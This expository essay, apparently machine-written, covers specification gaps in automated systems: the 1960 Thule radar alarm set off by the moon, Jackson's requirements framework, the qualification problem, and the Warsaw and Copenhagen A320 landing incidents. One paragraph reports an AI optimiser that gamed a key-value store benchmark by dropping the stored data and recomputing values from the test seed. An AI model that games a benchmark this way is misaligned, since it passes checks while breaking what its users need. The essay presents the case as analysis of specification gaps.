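# Specification gaps in narrow automated systems and when their autonomy is justified

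## What a specification says and what it can leave out

A narrow automated system is a machine or program that does one limited job, such as the controller that changes a set of traffic lights when a car pulls up. Its designers decide in advance what it will register, and its specification sets out what it must do in those terms. The specification relies on an environment model, which is the selection of objects, properties and regularities that the designers had in mind when they wrote it. For traffic lights, the model may include little more than a metal detector under the road, a certain amount of metal in each vehicle, and the time a car takes to cross the junction. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith noted in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that cyclists often have trouble with these lights because a bicycle contains too little iron to set off the detector. The controller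 can therefore do exactly what its designers specified and still leave a cyclist waiting at a red light.

An omission of this kind is a specification gap, meaning that the stated requirements or the environment model lack a feature on which acceptable behaviour depends. The cyclist can work around the gap by getting off and pushing, but gaps matter more as a system gains autonomy, which is permission to act without a person approving each action beforehand. A heating thermostat has that permission, and hardly anyone minds when it fires the boiler at four in the morning. Most people would object strongly to giving a radar computer the same permission over nuclear missiles. The stakes explain much of the difference, but the environments also matter. Few conditions in a cold house would surprise the thermostat's designers, while the radar's designers failed to specify several that occurred in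 the Arctic sky.

### The alarm at Thule

On 5 October 1960, the rising moon triggered an alarm in the US Air Force's Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). The Air Force was still testing the system's first site, at Thule in north-west Greenland. Four antennas, each bigger than a football field, swept two fans of radar energy across the Arctic, one above the other, and a computer used the echoes to estimate where each object was going. The moon crossed the lower fan and, twenty minutes later, the upper one. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, the alarm at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs went to level five, the highest level at the time.

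The radar was working. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, its pulses had travelled some 240,000 miles to the Moon and come back after 2.6 seconds, and on the screens they looked just like echoes from much nearer missiles. The search radars had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, and an echo from that distance takes about 0.03 seconds to return. A radar measures distance by timing each echo against a pulse it has sent, so a very late echo can look like a prompt one if the radar has sent newer pulses in the meantime. Apparently, the design depended on any echo strong enough to register coming from an object close enough to matter, and nobody had thought to write this down.

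Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* with this alarm. In Smith's version, the officers at an informal threat conference used common sense, considering that international tension was fairly low, that the system was new, and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) gives the same date, place and cause, and adds that the system reported a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty and that nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act. The two accounts are not independent, because both cite Edmund Berkeley's book *The Computer Revolution* and newspaper stories from December 1960.

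Ray's history mentions neither Khrushchev nor the 99.9 percent. In Ray's account, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer never predicted any points of impact. A 1975 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, in an extract published by the National Security Archive, gives the same explanation. Other accounts are more dramatic. Time described a "frantic flap" across the continent. McManus (1996), a former technician at the site, recalled in *BMEWS* thousands of warnings and the doors of Cheyenne Mountain shut for hours, although Ray puts NORAD's operations centre at Ent Air Force Base in 1960. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, noted that sources disagree about how calm people were. Official historians have some reason to play down a panic, so that question probably remains open. The cause is not disputed. The equipment worked, but its designers had not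 accounted for the moon.

The omission is odd because, by Ray's summary, the Air Force's 1957 requirement already asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The people who wrote it had thought about natural things overhead that a radar might mistake for missiles, but had left out the moon, the most conspicuous one. Engineers soon fixed the problem with a device McManus described, called the Moon Gater. It shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half, so they were no longer tuned to the moon's echoes when those arrived. Engineers then needed separate fixes for false alarms set off by vehicles driving near the antennas, by some of the site's own test equipment, and later by the growing number of satellites and satellite fragments.

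### Machine and environment

The software engineer Michael Jackson developed a precise way to locate such failures. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine, which is the computer and program that engineers will build, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people will see and judge the machine's effects. For a lift, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. The customer's requirement is a condition on the environment, namely that the car should come to a floor when somebody presses the button for it. The machine cannot control the car directly. It can only switch the motor on and off, set the motor's direction and read sensors in the shaft.

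Jackson therefore keeps three descriptions apart. The requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the world once the system is running. The environment assumptions, A, are what the designers take to be true of the world whatever the machine does. (Jackson's own letter for them is E.) The specification, S, is what the machine must do at its sensors and controls. The designers then have to show that

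A, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left. If the world behaves as A describes and the machine behaves as S specifies, then R is true, and proving it requires no other facts about the world. Pamela Zave, who developed the scheme with Jackson in the 1990s, even says that for requirements the environment "is the only thing".

The lift shows how the pieces fit. Jackson lists some assumptions:

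- The car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds when the motor comes on in the upward direction.
- The sensor at each floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it.
- When the motor goes off, a rising car travels another 8 inches and halts.

The specification can then be short: set the direction to up, switch the motor on, wait for the sensor at the wanted floor to come on, and switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car then coasts 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which no passenger will notice.

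Suppose the brake wears, and a rising car coasts for 14 inches. The machine still meets S, because it sets the direction, starts the motor, waits for the sensor and stops the motor as before. But the car comes to rest 5.75 inches above the floor, and somebody trips getting out. R has failed without any error in the program, because the deduction holds only if A is true. By then the floor sensor has gone off again, so the machine's inputs contain evidence of the trouble, but S contains no instruction to check it.

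Thule fits the same pattern, as does an airliner's runway overrun at Warsaw in 1993. At Thule, R was roughly that NORAD should be warned when, and only when, missiles were coming. S tied the alarm to certain echo patterns. A included the belief that only missiles and the few things the designers had already allowed for would produce those patterns. McManus recalls that the lunar echoes did not match the angles and speeds of a real threat, but that so many arrived that they swamped the computer. If that memory is right, A also included a belief about how many echoes would arrive.

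A system can also fall short because it lacks sensors. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the machine's inputs don't distinguish one passenger from another. The customer would have to change the environment first. The machine itself can also make assumptions wrong, because people adjust to it. A has to describe the world after installation, when they have adjusted, and Jackson remarks that such changes in traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict.

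### Why a proof does not settle the matter

Since the 1960s, computer scientists have developed methods for proving mathematically that a program is correct. At a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith said that such a proof would not have prevented the moonrise alarm.

The argument starts from how people build programs. They first form a model of the problem. The model for a program that gives drugs might treat absorption as proportional to the patient's weight and leave out the patient's taste in music. Every model has to leave things out, because a designer who tried to include everything would never get as far as acting. But an action affects the real thing, with all the properties the model left out. The drug helps or harms a whole body, and computers likewise act on the real world when they land planes.

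Two relationships can therefore go wrong, one between the program and the model and one between the model and the world. A proof of correctness concerns only the first. It shows that following the steps in the program will produce the result described in the specification. The designers formulate both the program and the specification in terms of the same model, so if the model omits the moon, the specification does too, and the proof can still succeed. Smith considered "correctness" a misleading name for this and proposed "relative consistency", a suggestion that Borning took up. Smith held that there was no theory of the second relationship. Simulation does not test it either, since a simulation runs inside a model.

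Smith saw some value in proofs, because writing one forces designers to spell out their model and exposes many bugs. But people mostly accept a program because it has worked for a good while in its intended setting. Borning agreed, but pointed out that while routine operation quickly exposes a problem like the rising moon, nobody can run a nuclear warning system through a series of real crises to find its other faults.

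A later essay, *The Moonrise Problem*, accepts Smith's verdict on program verification but disputes the wider pessimism. It sketches a warning system built around a learned model that predicts raw data of every sort, from radar readings to newspaper headlines, and asks what one would have to prove to trust it in situations that no engineer foresaw. The central step would be to prove that some variable inside the model matches what people mean by the start of a nuclear exchange. That would be a large advance on a hand-written list of things that are not missiles. However, the essay assumes that the model predicts well even in conditions unlike its training data, which is itself a claim about how the model relates to the world. The designers would be replacing many small unproved assumptions with one big one. That might be an improvement, but Smith's second relationship would still rest on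 evidence rather than proof.

### Requirement gap, model gap and evaluation gap

Smith's other main example is an arithmetic program which, unlike the case of the radar and the moon, hardly involves the outside world. Somebody writes a program that takes a number and returns two numbers whose product is that number. They prove that it meets this specification, then enter 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the specification allows that answer. They add a clause that neither answer may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. They could require both answers to be greater than 1, but no such answers exist for 13 or any other prime, so somebody has to decide what the program should do with primes.

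*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines terms that distinguish this case from the moonrise. The paper is about AI agents that produce software, but its definitions fit engineered systems generally. The requirement gap is the difference between what the responsible people want and what the stated requirements record. The factoring program has this gap. The model gap is the difference between the environment model and the real world, and it causes harm when what the model omits determines whether the system's behaviour is acceptable.

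The moonrise incident belongs under the model gap, where Smith's analysis puts it. The 1957 requirement listed meteors but not the moon, though nobody at NORAD doubted that they wanted no alarms from the moon. To think of listing it, someone would have had to know that the radar could detect the moon, which is a fact about the world. Borning files the incident under incomplete specifications, and the omission was arguably a fault in the requirement.

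Krentsel and colleagues attribute requirement gaps not only to omissions but also to ambiguity, conflict between two requirements, and changes in what people want. For example, an ambiguous order to "prioritize VIP traffic" may mean one thing to the network team and another to the billing team. Model gaps can also appear late, as when a program runs properly on a graphics processor for months until a driver update leaves it less memory than its designers assumed.

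Some failures involve both gaps. In one of their cases, an AI optimiser had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under each name and returns it on request. It raised throughput about sixfold by no longer storing the values. The benchmark generated its test data from a seed, so the new program kept the seed and recomputed each value when it was requested. The requirements did not state that a store must keep whatever its users put in, which few people would think to write down. The benchmark was also unrealistic, because its values were predictable and real users' values are not. Fixing either the requirements or the benchmark would have left the gap in the other.

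Krentsel and colleagues distinguish both from a third gap, the evaluation gap, in which a test suite or reviewer accepts a program that breaks the stated requirements under conditions the model includes. These are ordinary bugs, usually missed because the tests never reached those conditions. In Jackson's terms, either the program fails to meet S, or S and A together do not yield R. A formal proof can close this gap if the proof system is sound, and engineers have produced such proofs for real software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel. A proof cannot close the other two gaps, and Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that either is closed in an open and changing world. They connect this difficulty with what John McCarthy called the qualification problem.

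### Specification and performance in road vehicles

Car engineers have a related vocabulary. Their main reference is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), which covers functions that depend on a correct picture of the car's surroundings, from emergency braking to full self-driving. It leaves faults such as broken components to ISO 26262 and concentrates on hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It divides the causes of these hazards into performance insufficiencies and insufficiencies of specification, which may concern the whole vehicle or one of its electronic parts.

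If a car's specification requires it to brake for pedestrians and it misses one in fog, the specification covered the situation but the camera or software performed badly. This is called a performance insufficiency, or performance limitation. A car may also perfectly detect a police officer who is waving traffic through a red light and still do the wrong thing, because its specification doesn't cover that situation. A better camera would help with the first problem but not the second. The two can be hard for a bystander to tell apart, since in both cases a car with no broken parts behaves badly.

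Either kind of insufficiency can exist for a long time without causing harm. Engineers call the circumstance that turns it into hazardous behaviour a triggering condition. For a weak camera, fog is one. At Thule, the flaw was in the design from the start, and the triggering condition was the moon rising in front of the antennas. Because the moon rises often, the flaw appeared within days of the site's reaching initial operation. If the triggering condition had occurred only once every twenty years, an equally serious flaw could have stayed hidden for that long.

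Designers can rule out some triggering conditions by stating an operating domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work. In driving, the usual term is operational design domain. A household refrigerator's operating domain is, more or less, a kitchen. Smith imagined a contract that specifies an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius, and a customer who complains that the refrigerator fails upside down, in outer space, or with a hot toaster inside it. Anyone would blame the customer, though the contract mentions none of these things. The contract also doesn't forbid a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens. People who read contracts fill in such points from common sense, but a narrow system has only what its designers gave it. A stated domain also excludes only the conditions that somebody thought of. The Air Force wanted BMEWS to run full time and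 in all weathers, so its domain included the October night when the rising moon set off a false alarm.

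## When an omitted feature matters, and why no list of conditions is complete

The model behind a set of traffic lights can leave out the colour of the cars and the mood of the drivers without harm, but when it leaves out bicycles, cyclists have to wait. Every model omits almost everything, so designers need a way to tell harmful omissions from harmless ones. Under one test, a feature is relevant if knowing it would change the best action in at least one case.

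### A flooded road

Suppose an automated delivery car can take either a short road or a detour. On 1 trip in 1,000 the short road is deeply flooded, and driving in costs 500, in whatever units the owner uses for damage and lost time. The detour costs 1, and the short road costs nothing when dry. A car with no water in its model always takes the short road, at an average cost per trip of

0.001 × 500 = 0.5

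A car that senses the water takes the detour only when the road is flooded, so it pays

0.001 × 1 = 0.001

The difference of 0.499 per trip is the most the owner should pay for a perfect water sensor.

Now suppose that driving into the water costs only 0.5, perhaps for a wash. The detour still costs 1, so even a car that detected the flood should drive through it. The water is as deep and as frequent as before, but it matters to the choice only when driving in costs more than the detour.

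A feature is still relevant if it rarely changes the best action. If the road flooded on one trip in a million, the detour would still be the best action on that trip. But a sensor would save only about 0.0005 per trip, and the owner might sensibly do without it. Designers can therefore leave out a relevant feature on purpose, which is quite different from overlooking it.

Whether a feature matters also depends on the system's goals. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car has to slow down if people want to cross, however many there are. If it also has to keep its journey short, the number matters, because a large group takes longer to cross and another route may be quicker.

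### Searching for what matters

The flooded road involves one feature and two actions. *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* (Damm and Finkbeiner, 2011) shows how a computer could make the comparison for larger problems. A model's perimeter is the set of real-world phenomena it represents, and Damm and Finkbeiner asked whether widening that perimeter would let designers find a better control strategy.

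The main example is a driver assistance system whose first objective is safety and whose second is to avoid braking. A simple model includes obstacles, a warning signal, braking and tyre damage, but no lanes. After a warning, a car that doesn't brake may hit the obstacle, or may pass it safely because the obstacle is in the other lane. Neither choice is clearly better, because braking could be needless and not braking could be disastrous. A second model includes lanes, and a warning means the obstacle is in the car's own lane. The rule "brake if and only if there is a warning" then does at least as well as the alternatives whatever happens on the road.

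No strategy can guarantee safety, because a tyre may fail at the wrong moment, so a ranking by guarantees would rate them all equally bad. Damm and Finkbeiner compare strategies under the same sequence of outside events, and prefer one that never does worse than its rival. They call this "remorsefree dominance", since nobody looking back would have reason to wish for the other strategy. A lucky outcome doesn't count in a strategy's favour. An autopilot without a wind-shear sensor might land safely where a better-equipped one would abort the approach, but they still prefer the better-equipped one.

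Rakow builds on this work by adding the system's beliefs, meaning the internal pictures of the world from which it chooses its actions. The engineers supply five things:

- a design-time world, which is a formal model of the application domain, including the situations the system must master;
- a ranked list of goals;
- the observations that sensors and messages can provide;
- the knowledge that engineers build in or trusted sources send later;
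- the set of beliefs that the system has the resources to represent.

A search then determines whether any way of forming beliefs from these ingredients would let the system do as well as one with full access to the design-time world. The system must always choose an action that looks best according to its current belief. If a solution exists, the search returns a rule for forming beliefs and a matching strategy. If none exists, the engineers have to add something, such as a sensor or a piece of knowledge, or weaken the goals. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential, and Rakow intends the method for simple, abstract models early in a design.

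To find out what is relevant, the engineers repeat the search with fewer ingredients. A combination of knowledge, observations and possible beliefs is "weakly relevant" if it is sufficient and no smaller version of it is. There may be several such combinations. Suppose a system must calculate its average acceleration from its position, its speed and a clock, and its position readings go wrong in rain. Speed and time are enough, so the system doesn't need position. If the engineers build in the knowledge that it will not rain, position and time are also enough. Rakow calls an ingredient "relevant" if it has no alternative given the others.

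Neither method uses probabilities, and the way each one measures success affects which features count as relevant. Suppose the delivery car's first goal is never to enter deep water and its second is never to take the detour. Rakow's measure counts only the goals a strategy achieves whatever the environment does. A car with a water sensor can guarantee only the first goal, because a flood may force it to take the detour. A car without a sensor can guarantee the same goal by always taking the detour. The two cars therefore tie, and water counts as irrelevant, even though the second car makes 999 needless detours in every thousand trips. Damm and Finkbeiner's event-by-event comparison would favour the car with the sensor. An engineer using Rakow's method could get the same result by changing the second goal to "never take the detour when the road is dry".

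The more serious limitation is that the search treats the design-time world as the truth. Engineers might derive that world from scenario databases and test catalogues, and Rakow leaves its differences from the real world to later design steps. If the databases and catalogues contain no floods, the search can't identify water as relevant, because it only removes candidates from a list the engineers supplied.

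Damm and Finkbeiner call a model optimal if it yields a strategy that remains dominant however the model is refined, even with phenomena that nobody has named yet. But a refinement may only settle what the model left open, not contradict it. In their model with lanes, braking after a warning always prevents a crash unless a tyre fails. On sheet ice, a car with sound tyres might brake and crash anyway, so a world with ice is not a refinement of that model, and the model is optimal by their definition even though it omits ice.

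### When a fixed rule does better

One of Rakow's examples shows the effect of a single missing fact. A car called Ego approaches a junction where it is supposed to turn across the path of an oncoming car. Its first goal is to avoid a collision and its second is to make the turn. In the example, all red cars are fast and all blue cars are slow. Ego can turn if the oncoming car is fast enough to be out of the way in time, but should go straight on if the car is slow. Ego can't measure the other car's position, but it has a colour sensor. The sensor always swaps red and blue, and Ego's knowledge doesn't include that fact.

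When a slow blue car approaches, Ego mistakes it for a red one, concludes that it is fast, and turns into a collision. Ego also mistakes an approaching fast red car for a blue one and gives up a turn it could have made safely. Both choices are reasonable given what Ego believes.

Now suppose an engineer who knows about the fault adds a fixed rule to turn when the other car looks blue and go straight when it looks red. The rule is absurd by Ego's own beliefs, but it works because a sensor that always swaps two colours provides as much information as one that is always right. Ego had that information but could not interpret it correctly without knowing about the fault.

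A system can do well even with false beliefs. In another version, Ego always has the other car's colour wrong, but is also wrong about which colour makes turning dangerous. The two errors cancel out, so it drives as well as it would with full information.

Rakow does not conclude that fixed rules are better in general. A system that extrapolates from a good model may cope with an unforeseen event that no fixed rule covers. The engineer's patch also assumes that the colour sensor stays faulty. If a mechanic repairs the sensor and nobody removes the rule, Ego will start turning in front of slow blue cars again.

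### The qualification problem

In all these examples, somebody first has to list what might matter. The computer scientist John McCarthy ran into trouble with such lists when he tried to give programs common sense. He planned to write down what a program knows as sentences of logic, from which it would deduce what to do. In *Circumscription* (1980), he uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule for using a rowboat almost impossible to apply, yet anyone can still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

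The paper illustrates the difficulty with the puzzle *Missionaries and Cannibals*, in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a two-seat boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a puzzler who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When told that there is no bridge, the puzzler proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. On hearing the intended solution, the puzzler objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The puzzler can always raise another objection, however easy each one is to answer.

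McCarthy's proposed remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. It lets a reasoner assume that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the known facts. Let P(x) mean "x prevents the use of the boat", and let F(P) stand for everything known about such obstacles. For any property Φ, the rule allows the reasoner to assert

[F(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

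In words, if Φ fits everything known about obstacles, and everything with property Φ is an obstacle, then there are no other obstacles. Suppose the only known fact is that a leak in the boat is an obstacle, and let Φ(x) mean "x is the leak". Both conditions hold, so the reasoner concludes that the leak is the only obstacle. If somebody then reports that the oars are missing, Φ no longer fits the facts and the reasoner must withdraw the conclusion.

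In ordinary deduction, by contrast, if A, S ⊢ R holds, adding more statements on the left never stops R from following. News of a worn brake may show that A is false, but the deduction remains valid. Circumscription gives up this stability so that a reasoner can act on an incomplete list of conditions. As McCarthy acknowledges, its conclusions are correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Circumscription works as a rule of inference in puzzles, where by convention nothing exists beyond what is mentioned, but it is only a rule of conjecture on a real river bank.

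McCarthy argued against giving bridges and sea monsters low probabilities instead. He said people usually have no probabilities to assign, because they settle on the normal interpretation before they consider such possibilities. Similarly, only someone who has already thought of floods can give the flooded road a probability of 1 in 1,000.

### Specifications as contracts

Smith's refrigerator, used earlier as an example of an operating domain, raises the same problem in a commercial setting. Smith imagines a buyer who wants a contract so precise that anything an outside supplier delivers under it will be satisfactory. Besides keeping to its temperature range, the refrigerator must use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic metre. A supplier could meet those terms with a cold plastic bag, or with a deafening machine that weighs more than a ton. The buyer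 can add a clause to rule out each of these, but will then have the same trouble as the person explaining the puzzle.

The refrigerator shows more clearly than the rowboat that clauses can rule out too much as well as too little. A perfectly good refrigerator will not keep to that range if somebody unplugs it or spins it at 10,000 revolutions per minute, so a contract that requires it to do so always would exclude every real refrigerator. The same contract can still admit the plastic bag. The buyer therefore has to specify proper use as well as the machine, and proper use is no easier to define.

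Economists who study incomplete contracts recognise, as Krentsel and colleagues note, that contracts cannot specify every relevant contingency. The parties may fail to foresee an event, or they may leave it out because a clause would cost more to negotiate than it is worth, much as the car's owner might leave out a sensor for a one-in-a-million flood. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who have applied incomplete-contract theory to AI, stress that human contracts work partly because law and custom supply terms that the parties never wrote down. A machine with a written objective doesn't get those terms automatically.

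### Incomplete, or only unproven?

Smith held that a specification cannot, in general, include everything its author wants. The examples show that people can keep thinking of additions, but many of these make no difference to the task. A ferry operator can safely ignore sea monsters, for example. So the examples don't establish that every list of conditions must omit something relevant. If a system has few possible actions and modest goals, its list might well contain everything that matters.

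It is harder to know that a list of conditions is complete. Suppose engineers add a bicycle detector to a set of traffic lights and consider the job finished. Smith once saw lights turn green for the cross traffic when a tractor was only halfway across the junction, because the tractor was too slow for the timings in the model. The engineers could add slow vehicles to their list, which might then be complete, but they would have no way to be sure.

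Wording alone can make a list of conditions complete. "The road is safe to enter unless something makes it unsafe" covers every hazard. McCarthy accepts that such a sentence, read literally, conveys no information, though it does suggest trying the normal plan first. A car needs more than this, because no sensor can detect "something unsafe" in general. Its list has to be complete in terms of things the car can detect, which is much harder to achieve.

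Krentsel and colleagues argue for the more limited claim that nobody can generally show that a list is complete. A claim of completeness is about what the model leaves out, so reasoning inside the model can't establish it. Enlarging the model, even into a formal description of the whole world, raises the same question about the larger model. Engineers could test the system in the world instead, but many conditions are too expensive or dangerous to try, and some don't exist yet. Requirements have a similar problem, because people often recognise what they want only when they see a particular case. For example, a company may realise that it wants human approval for large refunds only after an AI agent has paid out a four-figure one.

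This argument applies to open and changing environments, but for some small, well-bounded tasks, people can show that a list of conditions is complete. In an open environment, even a list that contains everything relevant today may be incomplete next year, when there are new vehicles on the road or people have adapted to the system.

The two claims have different consequences. If every list had to omit something that mattered, designers could expect every system to encounter a relevant omission, like the rising moon, sooner or later. If the problem is only that nobody can certify that a list is complete, some systems will work for their whole lives without encountering one, though their owners can't be certain in advance which systems those are. The arguments of McCarthy, Smith, and Krentsel and colleagues support the second claim much better than the first.

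### Listing only the relevant features

A sceptic might reply that designers only have to list the relevant features, and that many tasks may have only a dozen or so. This is a good objection to any argument that models fail simply because the world is endlessly detailed.

But the objection doesn't explain how designers would find the dozen. To apply the relevance test to water, somebody has to think of water and have some idea of what would happen if the vehicle drove into it. Designers can't rule out a feature as irrelevant if they have never considered it. Nobody asked whether the moon was relevant to the radar at Thule, though anyone who had asked would have seen that it was.

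Damm and Finkbeiner's optimality check is probably the best available answer to this, because it covers some features that nobody has named. A designer might try to extend it to ice by making the model less definite, so that braking after a warning may or may not prevent a crash. Icy worlds would then count as refinements, but so would worlds in which braking causes a skid and a crash that the car would otherwise have avoided. Braking would no longer be dominant across all the refinements, and the check would find no strategy. If the designer keeps the assumptions firm, an unlisted feature may overturn the check's definite answer, but loosening them may leave no answer.

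In practice, car engineers settle for a partial understanding of the driving environment. In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety director at the car-parts maker Bosch, described driving as an "open context", meaning that nobody can fully specify its environment at design time. Burton expected that engineers would never understand that environment completely, and thought they should aim to understand it well enough within a stated operating domain, starting with a restricted set of scenarios and adding more as confidence grows. He also warned against too many restrictions. A car that may drive only in good light has to measure the light continuously, and it may have to hand control back to its driver more often, which is itself risky.

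## How systems behave when a relevant feature is missing

When a narrow system meets something its designers left out, it usually carries on. It can't report the omission, because even an error message is a response that somebody wrote for an event they foresaw. The program keeps reading its sensors and applying its rules, and the result depends on how those rules use the inputs. Four patterns turn up repeatedly in accident investigations and recall filings:

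- The system may act only when certain signals arrive, and they don't arrive although the action is needed.
- The system puts an unfamiliar thing into a familiar category and treats it accordingly.
- The system detects a hazard but has no adequate response to it.
- The system has an adequate response, but another of its goals takes priority.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Polish investigators found the aircraft serviceable, though three of its four main tyres were well worn.

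An A320 slows down on the runway in three ways. Spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, rise to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. The wheels also have brakes. On this aircraft, each of the three had its own condition:

- The spoilers needed compressed struts on both main landing gears, with a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots.
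- The reversers needed compressed struts on both sides.
- The brakes needed the wheels on both sides to reach 80 percent of a reference speed that a computer calculated.

The pilots could not override the conditions on the spoilers and reversers. Such interlocks exist because deploying either device in flight can be deadly. In 1991 a reverser opened in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, killing all 223 people on board. No single sensor on an airliner detects whether the plane is on the ground, so the A320's computers had to infer it from the struts and wheels.

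Jackson's scheme separates the parts. The requirement, R, is that the spoilers should extend when the pilots have selected them and the aircraft is on the ground, and never in flight. The specification, S, tells the computer to extend them, once selected, whenever the strut or wheel condition holds. To get from S to R, the designers also needed an assumption about the world. Let G mean that the aircraft is on the ground, C that both struts are compressed, and W that the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots. The assumption is then

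A: G ↔ (C ∨ W)

In words, the aircraft is on the ground exactly when C or W is true. This is reasonable for an ordinary landing, because the wheels spin up at touchdown, and by the time they have slowed down the aircraft's weight has settled on the struts. But A combines two claims:

(C ∨ W) → G

G → (C ∨ W)

The first assumption, that the signals never appear in the air, held at Warsaw, but the second, that they always appear on the ground, was false for nine seconds.

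The crew had heard reports of wind shear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path, and had added about 20 knots to their approach speed. They landed with the right wing low to counter a crosswind, but by then much of the wind was behind them. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The left wheels touched down nine seconds and 755 metres later.

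In between, the left strut was fully extended and the left wheels were off the ground, so C and W were both false. The crew had apparently concluded from the jolt on the right that the whole aircraft was down. They tried the brakes, and four seconds after the first contact they had the reverser levers at full, but the spoilers and reversers stayed shut, as S required. Once the left wheels were down, the spoilers took two seconds to extend fully, the brakes began to work after about four, and the reversers reached full power after five. The aircraft had 1,275 metres of water-covered runway left and ran off the end at 72 knots.

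A level landing would not have removed the problem entirely. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, modelled the landing numerically, using the official figures and some estimated aerodynamic ones. At 149 knots, roughly the airspeed when the nose wheel came down, the wings were still carrying about 49.5 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both struts took 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 on each. Leyman calculated that even with the wings level, the crew would have waited about four seconds for the aircraft to slow enough for both struts to compress.

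### How much the interlock mattered

The Polish investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes. A cockpit display showed that the tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and the crew landed too fast and too far along the runway when they could still have climbed away and tried again. The investigators named two contributing factors, the conditions that had to be met before the braking devices would work and an operations manual that didn't properly explain how extra speed lengthens a landing. They also noted the worn tyres, the water on the runway, and wind data that reached the control tower late.

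Leyman's model gives a rough idea of how much each factor mattered. Under the actual conditions, the aircraft would have needed about 3,160 metres to stop. Removing the delay in the spoilers and brakes reduces this to 2,745 metres, and limiting the extra airspeed to 20 knots instead reduces it to 2,700. Either change alone would have kept the aircraft on the runway, but only by 55 or 100 metres, a small margin for a model with guessed parameters. Leyman also thought the investigators had underrated aquaplaning, in which tyres ride on a film of water instead of gripping the surface. In his view, wheels with a proper grip would have spun up and released the spoilers early. But according to the official description of the logic, the wheels on both sides had to be turning, and the left ones were in the air.

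So the false assumption was one of several things that had to go wrong together, and Leyman concluded that looking for a single cause was pointless. Designers may learn more from the speed margin. The logic would have worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, but Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20, which leaves almost no margin in gusty weather. Airbus's manual allowed only 15.

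### Copenhagen, and the trouble with loosening the condition

One fix is to make the condition easier to meet, but that may also make it easier to meet during a bounce, when the aircraft may be about to fly again. Leyman notes that the larger Airbus A330 and A340 require only one main landing gear and the nose gear. At Warsaw the nose wheel came down three seconds after the right main wheels, so that rule would have saved about six seconds.

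A bounce at Copenhagen on 8 April 2022 caused a different problem with the same kind of signal. According to FlightGlobal's account of the Danish inquiry's findings, a TAP Air Portugal A320 touched down in gusty rain, and the crew selected full reverse thrust. The reversers began to open about two seconds later, when the engine computers received a signal that there was weight on the wheels. The aircraft then bounced, and the captain, unhappy with its attitude, pushed the thrust levers forward to abort the landing. At that moment the left landing gear lost its weight signal, which interrupted the closing of the left engine's reverser. The right gear lost its signal about a second later, after the right reverser had started to close.

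The aircraft therefore climbed away with one engine at high power and the other idling with its reverser open. At 1,600 metres past the start of the runway, it was 11 feet up and 65 metres left of the centreline. The crew shut down the left engine and landed safely using the other, and none of the 109 people on board was hurt.

Whereas the missing signal at Warsaw kept the reversers closed on an aircraft that had to stop, its loss at Copenhagen left a reverser open on an aircraft that had to fly. The logic in effect relied on the assumption that a reverser would not still be closing when the aircraft had no weight on its wheels. Pilots are supposed to make that assumption true by committing to the landing once they select reverse thrust. Both pilots knew this rule, but each was "convinced" that go-around thrust would close the reversers. The captain had experienced a similar event in 2019,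 when a reverser door came unlatched after an aborted landing, but it had seemed too minor for a formal investigation.

### What a classifier does with something new

The A320's conditions fit into a few lines, so investigators could read them and see which one had failed. Many newer systems depend on components trained on examples, and nobody writes down the rules these components follow. One common type is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories.

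A typical classifier gives each category a score, z, and then turns the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose a classifier's categories are vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian, and a horse walks into the road. If the categories score 2, 1 and 0.5, the softmax formula converts those scores to 63, 23 and 14 percent. The percentages always add up to 100, and they would be the same if every score were ten points lower, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. They therefore show how the categories compare with one another, but not whether any of them fits.

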